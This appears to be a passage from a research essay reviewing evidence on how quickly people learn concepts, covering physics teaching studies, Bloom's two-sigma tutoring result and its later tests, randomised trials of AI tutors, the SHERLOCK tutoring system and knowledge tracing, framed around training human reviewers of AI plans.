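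The 14 traditional courses, which relied mainly on lectures, had an average normalised gain of 0.23. The 48 courses that used what Hake calls interactive engagement averaged 0.48. In these courses, students work on activities and get immediate feedback by discussing them with each other or with teachers. A class that started at 40 percent would finish at about 54 percent with traditional teaching and 69 percent with interactive engagement. No course reached a gain of 0.7. Seven of the interactive courses stayed below 0.3, and Hake attributes their low gains to problems such as poorly prepared instructors. In the 30 courses that also gave a problem-solving test, classes that did well on concepts also did well on problems.

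Hake did not assign students to courses at random. Instructors sent in their own results, and Hake acknowledges that instructors whose classes made large gains were more likely to report them. The difference of 0.25 is nearly two standard deviations of the course averages. Hake likens this to the benefit of one-to-one teaching, but course averages vary much less than individual students' scores, so the figure can't be compared with an effect size such as Bloom's.

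Normalised gain can also give a rough comparison between mechanics and the faster cases:

| What people learned | Time | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---:|
| Sex of chicks in photographs | About 1 minute | 0.59 |
| 15 heart diagnoses (third-year students) | 88 minutes | 0.70 |
| Mechanics, traditional teaching | A course | 0.23 |
| Mechanics, interactive teaching | A course | 0.48 |

A one-term course with three classes a week and some homework takes about 100 hours, much of it spent on material other than the concept of force. The tests also differ in difficulty, so small differences between the gains mean little. These factors are much less likely to explain the difference in time.

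### Adding an idea and replacing one

The readers of the chick sheet already knew what "round" and "flat" meant, and only had to learn where to look. They also had no strong beliefs about chicks. Their first guess seems to have been that a prominent bead meant a male, which was partly right. But physics students arrive with an idea of force that they use every day. Friction soon stops a shopping trolley when nobody pushes it, so the belief that motion needs a force works well in everyday situations like this one.

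Chi's 2008 chapter *Three Types of Conceptual Change* distinguishes between adding to what a person knows and changing it. Some changes are easy. Twelve eighth-graders held 31 false beliefs about blood circulation, such as that the heart puts oxygen into the blood. They corrected 71 percent of these beliefs after reading a text that contradicted them. They already had the idea of an organ that supplies oxygen, and only had to replace the heart with the lungs.

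Chi argues that force is harder because students put it in the wrong category. They think of it as a kind of substance that an object can contain, pass on and use up. In physics, force is an interaction between objects, which Chi classes as a process. Substances and processes have no properties in common. For example, a baseball game can last two hours, but a cake can't. Contradicting a single belief therefore leaves the category in place. A student who hears that ice doesn't contain a "cold substance" may just wonder what other substance it contains.

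In a 1988 study by Law and Ogborne, which Chi describes, a student wrote a computer program to express her ideas about motion. She expected it to give gravity as the cause of an apple's fall. When it didn't, she willingly changed her rule, and then changed it again, but she kept the assumption behind all her rules, that every motion needs something to supply a force.

A child who thinks whales are fish can reclassify them fairly easily, because she already knows what a mammal is. Science students may lack the category they need. When heat spreads through a room, for example, vast numbers of molecules collide at random, and no single molecule controls the result. Chi calls this an emergent process, and proposes that teachers first explain what such processes have in common and make students aware that they have been using the wrong category. Chi predicted that this would help, but knew of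 no research that had tried to correct students' categories directly.

Andrea diSessa has a different explanation, known as "knowledge in pieces". On this view, people have many small intuitions about force rather than one mistaken theory. They expect, for example, that more effort produces a bigger result or that motion naturally dies away, and the situation affects which intuitions come to mind. Most are useful in some situations. In *What changes in conceptual change*, diSessa and Sherin (1998) argue against the standard picture of conceptual change and treat a concept such as force as a way of getting the same kind of information from very different situations. A student who has learned to do this with a sliding book may still fail with a thrown ball.

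A student's wrong answers should follow a consistent pattern if Chi is right, and vary from one situation to another if diSessa is right. Law and Ogborne's study gives some support to both, because some students had a clear framework for thinking about motion and others had none.

On Chi's account, most of the teaching time goes into building a new category, and learners should then pick up other ideas in that category more quickly. On diSessa's, the time depends on how many kinds of situation the learner has to handle. This dependence could partly explain why chick sexing is faster to learn than mechanics, even without any conflict between old and new ideas, since the chick rule answers one question about one kind of object, while force applies to everything that moves.

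Before teaching a concept, a trainer can use a multiple-choice test to look for conflicting beliefs. Someone who knows nothing about the subject should score about as well as by guessing. Hake notes that students with completely non-Newtonian ideas may score below the 20 percent expected from guessing, because the wrong answers appeal to them. Experienced people can also have conflicting beliefs. The principles grandmasters already knew made it harder for them to learn AlphaZero's ideas. If a reviewer scored below chance on questions about an AI system's plan, a one-page explanation probably wouldn't be enough for them to understand it.

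## Bloom's two-sigma tutoring result and its later tests

Unlike the writer of a one-page explanation, a tutor can see what each learner has misunderstood and correct it before the learner builds on it. In his 1984 essay "The 2 Sigma Problem", the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with a tutor scored two standard deviations higher, on average, than pupils in an ordinary class. Schools couldn't afford a tutor for every pupil, so he challenged researchers to find cheaper methods that worked almost as well. Software developers have been trying to meet that challenge since the 1980s, and AI chatbots have renewed their hopes.

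The graph in Bloom's essay shows three smooth curves that he drew by hand to illustrate the effect. His evidence came from the doctoral dissertations of Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Von Hippel went back to the dissertations for his article in Education Next and found small but well-designed experiments that had produced an effect of two standard deviations, though tutoring was only part of the reason.

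### Three weeks of probability or cartography

Anania and Burke randomly assigned pupils to one of three kinds of teaching for three weeks. Fourth- and fifth-graders, aged about 9 to 11, learned probability, and eighth-graders, aged about 13, learned cartography. Anania and Burke chose these subjects because the pupils had not studied them.

Some pupils had ordinary lessons with a whole class and took a quiz at the end of each unit. Others had class lessons with mastery learning, in which a teacher tests pupils, corrects their mistakes and tests them again before moving on. The rest learned only from a tutor, who also tested and corrected them. Tutored pupils who scored below 80 percent on a quiz in Anania's study, or below 90 percent in Burke's, reviewed the concepts they had missed and took a new quiz, then another if necessary.

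On the final test, the tutored pupils scored two standard deviations above the ordinary classes, and the mastery classes, which had no tutors, scored about 1.1 above. Von Hippel therefore credits testing and correction with 1.1 of the two sigmas, which leaves 0.9 for tutoring. Kulik and Fletcher, in a review of tutoring research, attribute 0.8 to the tutors and point out that neither Anania nor Burke tested tutoring alone. The 0.9 is what a tutor added for pupils already getting quizzes and corrections. Tutoring without the quizzes might have raised scores by more than 0.9, because a good tutor notices many of the same mistakes during the lesson.

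Bloom wrote that tutored pupils needed very little corrective work, but Anania's results contradict him. Her tutored pupils scored 11 percentage points higher on the retest than on the original quiz in the first week, 20 points higher in the second and 30 in the third. Some improvement would have happened anyway, since a few of the pupils who fail a quiz are just unlucky, but luck is unlikely to explain why the improvement nearly tripled.

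Individual attention doesn't account for all of the remaining 0.9 either. Anania and Burke trained the tutors, but not the class teachers, to summarise often, ask leading questions and give enough examples. Burke thought the most important part of the training was learning to manage corrections. Burke's tutored pupils also got about an hour more teaching each week than the ordinary classes, or roughly three hours over the experiment.

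The test covered only what the pupils had just studied. Von Hippel doubts that the same teaching could raise scores by two standard deviations on a broad exam such as the SAT, the American college admissions test, especially in three weeks. This limitation matters less for a reviewer who has to learn one new idea, because a narrow test would be appropriate.

Two sigmas is how far the tutored students were ahead of the ordinary classes after three weeks, but it doesn't measure how much faster they learned. To measure that, Anania and Burke would have had to keep teaching the ordinary classes until they reached the tutored students' level, and then count the extra weeks.

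### What tutoring achieves on average

Nobody has repeated the two-sigma result. In 1982, two years before Bloom's essay, Cohen, Kulik and Kulik reviewed 65 studies of tutoring. Von Hippel gives their average effect as 0.33 standard deviations, and Kulik and Fletcher give it as 0.40. Only one of the 65 studies, a dissertation in which 32 pupils received tutoring, found an effect of two standard deviations. However, a later review, *Cross-Age Tutoring*, describes the tutors in these studies as schoolchildren, so the 1982 average is a poor guide to how effective trained adult tutors can be.

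Later reviews that included teachers and other adults as tutors still found much smaller effects than Bloom's. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020) reported an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, and none of the 96 studies it reviewed reached two. The published version, *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (2024), gives an average of 0.29 across 89 trials. Teachers and paid classroom assistants had larger effects than volunteers or parents.

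*What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024), the largest review, combined 265 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations. Among American programmes that used standardised tests written by outsiders, the average fell to 0.21 for programmes with 400 to 999 pupils and to 0.16 for those with 1,000 or more. Larger programmes tended to provide less tutoring and to give each tutor more pupils, and recent studies suggest that schools often carry out large programmes less well.

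A company preparing a few dozen reviewers could avoid most of these problems by hiring good tutors and giving them enough time, so the averages for small programmes may be more relevant. But those averages may also be inflated, because small programmes often select similar pupils, whose scores vary little.

These reviews cover schoolchildren. Adults have gained far more in at least one case, the Navy's Digital Tutor, but they studied for 16 weeks. Until recently there was little evidence on what an adult could learn from a tutor in an hour or two.

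### One hour with an AI tutor

For *StudentBench* (2026), Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues tutored adults for the GRE, an American admissions test for postgraduate courses. The company Handshake AI funded the study, invited students through its own platform and paid them $50 a session. The analysis includes 2,383 people, most aged 18 to 24.

Each student took a 27-question test of either mathematics or verbal reasoning and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. For the next hour, they chatted by text with one of 13 AI tutors, had a video call with a human tutor, or watched educational videos unrelated to the GRE. They then took a second test without help, with new questions that matched the originals in topic, format and difficulty. The tutors knew what the student had got wrong on the first test but had no access to the second.

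Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.08 to 8.21. That is between one and two extra correct answers out of 27. Northcutt and colleagues equate 4.09 points with 0.25 standard deviations of learning gains, so the benefit in standard deviations is:

$$\frac{6.15}{4.09} \times 0.25 \approx 0.38$$

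This calculation uses the spread in how much students improved. Tutoring reviews normally use the spread of the scores themselves, which was about 20 points on the first test. Dividing 6.15 by 20 gives an effect of about 0.3, similar to the average for human tutoring in schools.

The AI tutors also did about as well as the human ones, who were former GRE question writers or had at least five years' experience of GRE tutoring. Students with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. Northcutt and colleagues counted the two kinds of tutoring as equivalent if this whole interval fell within 4.09 points of zero. That margin is wide, at two thirds of the benefit of AI tutoring, but the interval is narrower, so the AI tutors were probably not much worse overall. The mathematics results met the standard for equivalence on their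 own, but the verbal results did not.

The cheapest AI tutor, Google's small model Gemma 4 31B, also met the standard and cost about seven cents a session. A human tutor would cost about $75. At the AI tutor's price, a tutor for every learner is affordable, as Bloom had hoped, although the benefit is far smaller than he described.

Northcutt and colleagues excluded 186 AI tutoring sessions, about 8 percent of such sessions, because the students had participated too little. Students in the video group could not be excluded for this reason, so the exclusions may have exaggerated the benefit of AI tutoring. If the excluded students had gained nothing from tutoring, including them would reduce the benefit from 6.15 points to about 5.7.

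A more serious limitation is that no group spent the hour working through practice questions alone. In the mathematics sessions, students who solved more practice problems correctly also improved more, so practice may explain much of the benefit. The students also took the second test immediately, and they would have met most of the GRE's mathematics at school. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how quickly adults improve at a familiar kind of test than of how quickly they learn a new concept.

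Von Hippel describes a programme in Chicago high schools in which pupils met a tutor in pairs for 45 minutes a day and gained between 0.16 and 0.37 standard deviations in mathematics. Over a full school year that is more than 100 hours of tutoring, for an effect about the same size as that of the one-hour GRE session. This does not mean that an hour with an AI is worth a year with a human tutor, because the comparison pupils in Chicago were still going to school, whereas the GRE comparison group watched unrelated videos.

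### Other trials of AI tutors

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) describes an early experiment that used ready-made hints instead of conversation. It tested 274 people on four areas of mathematics. Those who saw ChatGPT's hints gained 17 percent, compared with about 2 percent for those who had no help. Human tutors' hints produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference could have been due to chance.

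Kestin and colleagues (2025) made a more demanding comparison by randomly assigning undergraduates to an AI physics tutor or to an active-learning class, the kind of teaching that did best in Hake's survey of mechanics courses. According to *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, which summarises the trial, the students with the AI tutor learned more in less time. The AI tutor followed a structured lesson design, so the design may have contributed as much to the result as the AI did.

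*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, describes a much larger trial, with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. The researchers asked teachers to use Google's chatbot in half of their lessons for eight weeks, or 12 hours in all, and the pupils' scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) compared an AI tutor with human tutors in five British secondary schools. The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, worked through short units of multiple-choice mathematics questions on Eedi's teaching platform. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform showed a written hint or opened a text chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. The pupil then retried the question and later moved on to a unit on a new topic.

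| Help after a wrong answer | Same question, second attempt | First question of the next unit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with human supervision | 93.0% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points on the next unit is uncertain, with a 95 percent credible interval from 1.4 points behind the human tutors to 12.4 points ahead. Human tutors also checked every message LearnLM drafted before the pupil saw it, so the trial compared human tutors with human tutors who had an AI drafting their messages. They approved about three quarters of the drafts with trivial changes or none, and most often stepped in because LearnLM's questions were frustrating the pupil.

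The table also shows that the results depend heavily on the choice of test. Human tutors beat written hints by 26 points when pupils retried the question they had just discussed, but by less than five points on the next topic. Judging by the retry alone would greatly overestimate how much the pupils had learned.

### When AI help improves the work but not the learner

If an AI can do an exercise for the learner, good work on it may show nothing about what the learner knows. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of recent experiments, describes one in which Fan and colleagues had 117 people write essays. ChatGPT raised essay scores but had no detectable effect on what the writers learned about the subject.

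In other experiments, learners ended up knowing less. Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand high-school pupils access to AI while they practised mathematics. Pupils whose version worked like ordinary ChatGPT solved more practice problems, but then scored 17 percent lower on an unaided exam than pupils who had practised without AI. Another version gave hints prepared by teachers instead of solutions, which removed almost all of the harm.

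Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested people closer to the position of a reviewer. They recruited 52 programmers, most with more than three years' experience, to learn Trio, a set of tools for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. Half could ask for help from an AI assistant using OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution to both tasks if asked.

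Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the programmers who had used AI averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the others, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time.

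The gap was widest on questions where the programmers had to find errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because those without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own. Finding errors is also the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
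|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

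The programmers who asked for explanations learned about as much as those who had no AI, and took about as long. Only two people did clearly better. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been more interested or more able. The table therefore can't show that telling the others to ask for explanations would have raised their scores.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a similar pattern in a set of trials with 1,222 participants. AI help improved their immediate performance but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. This decline occurred mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

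### Why ordinary chatbots sometimes help

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit from an ordinary, unrestricted chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay on it. Most knew little about their topic. About half were allowed to use AI, and roughly two thirds of those did.

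Students without AI answered 31 percent of questions correctly before the session and 56 percent afterwards, an improvement of about one standard deviation. Access to AI added another 6.7 percentage points, or 0.27 standard deviations. A week later, on a new test that everyone took unaided, the students who had been allowed AI were still 5.1 points ahead.

This is some of the most relevant evidence for how fast adults can learn unfamiliar material. Most of the improvement came from ordinary study, and the AI increased the gain from study by about a quarter. But the test at the end of the session had only five multiple-choice questions. It shows that the students had picked up some facts and basic ideas, which is a long way from being able to judge a plan that uses them.

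These students may have gained while the programmers lost because the AI replaced a different type of work. Students allowed to use AI spent 12 percent less time writing and 10 percent more time reading and searching for the information that the test covered. The programmers handed over to the AI the coding and debugging that were the best practice for their quiz. Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with 13 other randomised experiments on AI and learning. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often occurred where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains where it acted as a coach.

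Newer AI systems can complete whole tasks with little human involvement. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from working with these systems, because users no longer have to think about what to ask. A reviewer who spends months approving an AI's work might therefore gain experience without learning the concepts behind it.

### Explanations that AI judges rate highly

An AI system that proposes a plan could also write the lesson that explains it. If other AI systems could reliably pick the best explanations, a company could produce good lessons without testing each one on people. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried this approach with a simple strategy for finding faults.

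Suppose one of eight parts in an electrical circuit is broken. A test that checks one part will probably leave seven suspects, while a test that separates the parts into two groups of four always leaves four. The best first test therefore splits the suspects as evenly as possible. Ai and colleagues scored people's choices by how much information the test would provide:

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

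Here $p$ is the share of suspects in the smaller group. An even split gives one bit, and a one-to-seven split gives 0.54 bits. Ai and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that the best available test in each problem got the maximum score.

A computer program learned the strategy from examples, and several language models turned what it learned into plain-English explanations. Three AI judges rated these explanations higher than ones a single model had written directly. In two other subjects, a game and a sorting method, the judges also rated the new explanations higher than hand-written ones that had helped people learn in earlier studies.

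Ai and colleagues then taught the strategy to adults recruited online and analysed results for 144 of them. Forty practised on circuits and saw whether their answers were right, but got no explanation. Another 62 also read the AI-written explanations, and 42 read short ones by human experts. Everyone then chose the best first test in new problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three types of problem. With groups of this size, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but its results don't support the judges' high ratings.

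The experts' explanations may have helped participants who had done well on their first problem. Among these 56 people, those who read the experts' explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those who had no explanation. The AI-written explanations gave this group no advantage. Ai and colleagues found this only after dividing the participants in several ways, so another experiment would need to confirm it.

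Ai and colleagues suspect that the AI-written explanations were too long. The judges' criteria included depth and level of detail, but an explanation can do harm if reading it takes more effort than working out the problem. The experts mostly just stated the rule, much as the one-page sheet on chick sexing had done. The judges also missed mistakes. For one of the three lessons, some of the highest-scoring explanations ignored the structure of the circuit, and the researchers had to reject them by hand.

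The language models came from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be better at writing and judging explanations. But human experts' ratings were also unreliable in the GRE study. Experienced tutors compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, and some AI tutors they rated poorly taught as well as human tutors. To find out whether an explanation has prepared a reviewer, its author would need to test how well the reviewer judges new cases without help.

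## SHERLOCK and other intelligent tutoring systems

In the 1980s, the US Air Force and the University of Pittsburgh built SHERLOCK, a computer program to teach technicians to find faults in electronic equipment. It was an early intelligent tutoring system, software that models what a learner knows and chooses problems and hints accordingly. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) reports that 20 to 25 hours with SHERLOCK improved technicians' handling of difficult, rare faults about as much as four years on the job.

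### Practice on faults that seldom occur

The technicians repaired electronics from F-15 fighter aircraft. When a unit seemed faulty, a technician in the repair shop connected it to a test station, a machine containing up to 324 cubic feet (about nine cubic metres) of electronics. The station sent the unit the signals it would receive in flight and measured the response. If the unit failed, the fault could be in the unit, the connecting cables or the station. Faults in the station were the hardest to find, because it handled a vast number of signals and very little of what it did was visible.

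*Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs* (Gott, 1995) says that expertise in this kind of work takes eight to ten years to develop, partly because test stations seldom break down. When one does, the shop wants it fixed quickly and often gives the job to its most experienced people. Trainees learn from whatever happens to break, in no useful order.

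SHERLOCK let trainees practise on a simulated station, with 34 problems that became progressively harder. They could swap parts, measure voltages and run tests, and the program shortened the routine work that takes up much of a real repair. Trainees in the first trial spent an average of 20 hours on the problems, or about 35 minutes on each. A trainee on the job would have to get a station fault every six weeks to see 34 in four years. If faults came up less often than that, 20 hours of SHERLOCK provided more of the relevant practice than four years of work.

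### Extracting the experts' reasoning

To write the problems and hints, the developers needed to know how experts find faults. Like the chick sexers, experts often can't explain their methods when asked. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for working out the knowledge and reasoning behind skilled performance. *A Procedural Guide to Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hall, Gott and Pokorny, 1995) describes a version that the Air Force developed through studies of more than 200 technicians. SHERLOCK's developers used a similar analysis.

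In the interviews, one expert makes up a realistic fault, and another tries to find the cause by describing each action he would take. The first expert tells him the result of each action. The second expert doesn't know the cause in advance, because experts who do know it consider fewer possible causes.

At every step, an interviewer asks the expert for the reason behind the action (the "precursor"), the action itself, its result and the expert's interpretation of the result. The method is called PARI, after the initials of these four parts. For example, a technician might want to know whether a circuit card is getting a good input signal, measure the voltage there, read the expected 18 volts, and conclude that the fault must be further along the circuit. The expert later reviews the solution and describes what else he could have done and what a different result would have meant.

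The interviewers repeat this with several experts, who often solve the same problem in different ways, and then with less experienced technicians. The developers compared the groups to decide what to teach. Novices mostly swapped parts until the fault went away, which requires little more than knowing which parts the failed test had used. Intermediate technicians also relied heavily on the station's diagnostic programs. Experts could do both, but they were more willing to take measurements, which requires knowing what signal to expect at a given point. SHERLOCK's main goal was therefore to give trainees a mental picture of the circuit that a test uses.

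In a small experiment based on the same kind of analysis, a human tutor gave seven novices three to five problems each, at about an hour per problem. Hall and colleagues scored the novices on efficiency, meaning whether they chose actions that gave the most information for the least time and effort. The average score rose from 37 to 92, and was 93 on another test after a weekend. The experiment had no control group, and the test problems were of the same type as the practice problems, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the task. Still, a few hours of tutoring seem to have been enough once the tutor knew which ideas the novices lacked.

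Developers could interview an AI system about its plan in much the same way, but they would need to check that the reasons it gave were the ones that had produced the plan. A second technician can challenge a colleague's bad explanation, but there may be nobody who can challenge the AI system's if its plan depends on ideas that no human has.

### Coaching during a problem and review after it

A trainee who got stuck could ask SHERLOCK for a hint. The first hint might be a question, such as which relays a piece of test code was setting and how the trainee could check them. If that didn't help, a more explicit hint named the pins to measure. SHERLOCK coached trainees less as they progressed. Trainees rated the program highest for teaching them how to approach a fault, and lower for the usefulness and timing of its hints.

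A second version, SHERLOCK 2, added a review after each problem. Trainees could replay their steps, see them beside an expert's solution, and go through that solution in more detail. They also used a set of troubleshooting principles to diagnose their own mistakes, and compared their diagnosis with the program's. Gott believes the review added considerable value, but acknowledges that the trial didn't test each feature separately to measure its contribution.

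### What "four years" means

The first trial took place at two air bases. Sixteen trainees used SHERLOCK over an average of 12 working days, while 16 others with similar test scores continued their usual on-the-job training. None of the trainees were new to the work. The SHERLOCK group averaged 28 months' experience and the comparison group 37. Thirteen senior technicians, who averaged 114 months, took the test as a benchmark.

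The second trial, of SHERLOCK 2, involved 18 users, a comparison group of 23, and 13 senior technicians who averaged more than ten years' experience. In the main test in both trials, technicians talked through how they would find a fault, and an examiner told them the result of each action.

| Average score | SHERLOCK users | Comparison group | Senior technicians |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First trial, before training | 57 | 53 | 82 |
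| First trial, after training | 79 | 59 | – |
| Second trial, first verbal problem | 95 | 59 | 85 |
| Second trial, second verbal problem | 91 | 58 | 86 |
| Second trial, written test | 87 | 75 | 86 |
| Unfamiliar station, verbal problem | 82 | 55 | 91 |
| Unfamiliar station, written test | 80 | 72 | 88 |

In the first trial, SHERLOCK users scored about one standard deviation above the comparison group and three points below the senior technicians. In the second, they scored slightly higher than the senior technicians on the station they had practised on, so they had reached expert-level performance on this test. On a simulated station they had never seen, they remained well ahead of the comparison group but fell behind the senior technicians, so only part of their skill transferred.

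SHERLOCK users' scores were also unusually consistent. On the first verbal problem in the second trial, the standard deviation was 5 points among SHERLOCK users and 37 in the comparison group. Some people in the comparison group must have done well and others very badly, whereas almost everyone who had used SHERLOCK did well. SHERLOCK users also swapped far fewer parts and took more voltage measurements, as experts do. However, SHERLOCK users were not significantly better at avoiding unsafe actions.

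Neither trial followed anyone for four years, so the figure has to come from comparing people with different amounts of experience. The averages from the first trial allow a rough version of the calculation. Before training, the 32 trainees averaged 55.2 points with 32.5 months' experience, and the senior technicians averaged 82.2 points with 114 months. That is about one extra point for every three months on the job. SHERLOCK users then gained 22.1 points, while the comparison group gained 5.5:

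$$\frac{22.1 - 5.5}{(82.2 - 55.2)/(114 - 32.5)} \approx 50 \text{ months}$$

The result is just over four years, but it would be lower if the technicians had levelled off after their first few years, as the Navy's may have done. The calculation also assumes that the senior technicians' whole lead comes from experience, but some of it may reflect ability.

SHERLOCK users matched four years of improvement only in diagnosing one kind of fault, and they started with more than two years on the job. The comparison group spent the same weeks doing ordinary work, in which station faults were rare. The trials therefore can't show whether SHERLOCK was better than 20 hours with a human tutor or with a simulator that had no coaching.

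There is little evidence on retention. Alan Lesgold, who led the Pittsburgh team, reports in *Improving Skills of Technicians and Other Middle-Level Skilled Workers* (2017) that results were strong both immediately after training and six months later. But he gives no scores for the later test, so it is unclear how much the technicians had forgotten.

### How a tutor tracks what a learner knows

A tutoring system has to infer what learners know from what they do. SHERLOCK compared their moves with a map of the plans and actions that experts and novices might use on each problem. Many later systems use Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s while working on a tutor for computer programming. The method breaks a subject into small skills and keeps a running estimate of the probability that the learner knows each one.

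The calculation uses four parameters for each skill:

- **Initial knowledge** is the probability that the learner knows the skill before practising it.
- **Learning** ($t$) is the probability that a learner who doesn't know the skill learns it during one practice opportunity.
- **Guess** ($g$) is the probability that a learner who doesn't know the skill answers correctly anyway.
- **Slip** ($s$) is the probability that a learner who knows the skill makes a mistake.

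If $p$ is the current estimate, a correct answer changes it to:

$$p_{\text{correct}} = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)g}$$

A wrong answer changes it to:

$$p_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)(1-g)}$$

The program then allows for the chance that the learner has just learned the skill from the feedback:

$$p_{\text{next}} = p_{\text{answer}} + (1 - p_{\text{answer}})t$$

Here $p_{\text{answer}}$ is whichever of the two earlier results applies.

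Suppose a trainee has a 30 percent chance of knowing a skill at the start, and the probabilities of learning, guessing and slipping are 0.15, 0.2 and 0.1. If the trainee answers correctly, the first formula gives 0.27 divided by 0.41, or about 0.66. Adding the chance of learning raises this to 0.71. If the trainee answers wrongly, the estimate falls to 0.05 and then rises to 0.19. Three correct answers in a row from the start would bring the estimate to 0.99. Programs often treat 0.95 as mastery and move on to another skill.

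The guess parameter is especially important when a reviewer only approves or rejects plans, because someone who understands nothing will be right about half the time. If $g$ is 0.5 and the other values stay the same, the reviewer needs five correct answers in a row to pass 0.95, instead of three. Asking reviewers to identify the flaw in a plan would make guessing harder, so each answer would be better evidence of what they knew.

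The standard version assumes that learners never forget a skill, so a high estimate at the end of a course doesn't measure retention. Developers also normally estimate the four parameters from the answers of many earlier learners. A concept that an AI system has just discovered would have no earlier learners, so the developers would have to start with guesses.

### How much practice one skill takes

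Tutoring systems' records can also show how quickly people learn. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger et al., 2023) analysed 1.3 million observations from 27 datasets on students using online practice systems in mathematics, science and language courses, from elementary school to college. Each observation recorded how a student did on one attempt at practising a single skill, and the system gave instruction after a mistake.

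Students had usually attended lectures or done readings on a skill before practising it, but they got only about 65 percent of first attempts right. Accuracy then rose by about 2.5 percentage points per practice opportunity. Koedinger and colleagues measured this as an increase of 0.1 in the log odds (the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). They treated 80 percent accuracy as mastery. Reaching it from 65 percent means raising the log odds from 0.62 to 1.39, so a typical student needs seven or eight opportunities.

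Students differed much more in where they started than in how fast they improved. The lower half began at about 55 percent and the upper half at about 75 percent, but nearly everyone gained a similar amount per opportunity. At a gain of 0.1 log-odds per opportunity, a student who starts at 55 percent needs about 12 opportunities to reach 80 percent, and one who starts at 75 percent needs about three. This suggests that a trainer who wants reviewers to learn a concept quickly should focus more on finding people who already know the surrounding subject than on finding fast learners.

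The main objection is that the starting scores may already reflect differences in learning speed. Two students who attend the same lecture and begin practice at 55 and 75 percent may have known equally little beforehand, in which case the second learned faster from the lecture. In the model, this would appear as a difference in starting knowledge. Koedinger's result therefore applies to improvement during well-supported practice, and doesn't show that people learn equally fast in general.

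Opportunities also vary in length. Fletcher and Kulik's *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* cites a finding by Corbett that some undergraduates took about seven times as long as others to learn elements of the programming language LISP. Some students may need more opportunities, spend longer on each one, or both. Fletcher and Kulik think prior learning is a primary cause of such gaps, which fits Koedinger's emphasis on starting knowledge. But an employer planning reviewers' training needs to know how many hours they will take, and a count of opportunities doesn't provide that.

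The statistical method can also make students' learning rates look more alike than they are. Many students practise a given skill only a few times, so their individual rates are hard to estimate, and models of this kind pull uncertain estimates towards the average. The skills were also parts of ordinary courses that teachers already knew how to break into small steps. Nobody has shown that seven or eight opportunities to practise would be enough to learn an idea like Newtonian force, which students can practise for years without understanding.

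### What tutoring systems achieve on average

SHERLOCK is one of the more successful intelligent tutoring systems. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review, *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*, compared several kinds of tutoring with no tutoring. Programs that responded only to a learner's final answer had an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Those that responded to each step of a solution averaged 0.76, and human tutors averaged 0.79. By this measure, software had nearly matched human tutors, as Bloom had hoped, but neither came close to two standard deviations.

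More detailed interaction didn't keep raising the effect. Programs that discussed the reasoning within each step averaged only 0.40, although VanLehn had fewer studies of these. The large difference between responding to answers and responding to steps is easier to explain, because a technician may replace the right part by luck, but a program that follows every measurement can check whether the technician had a reason to suspect it.

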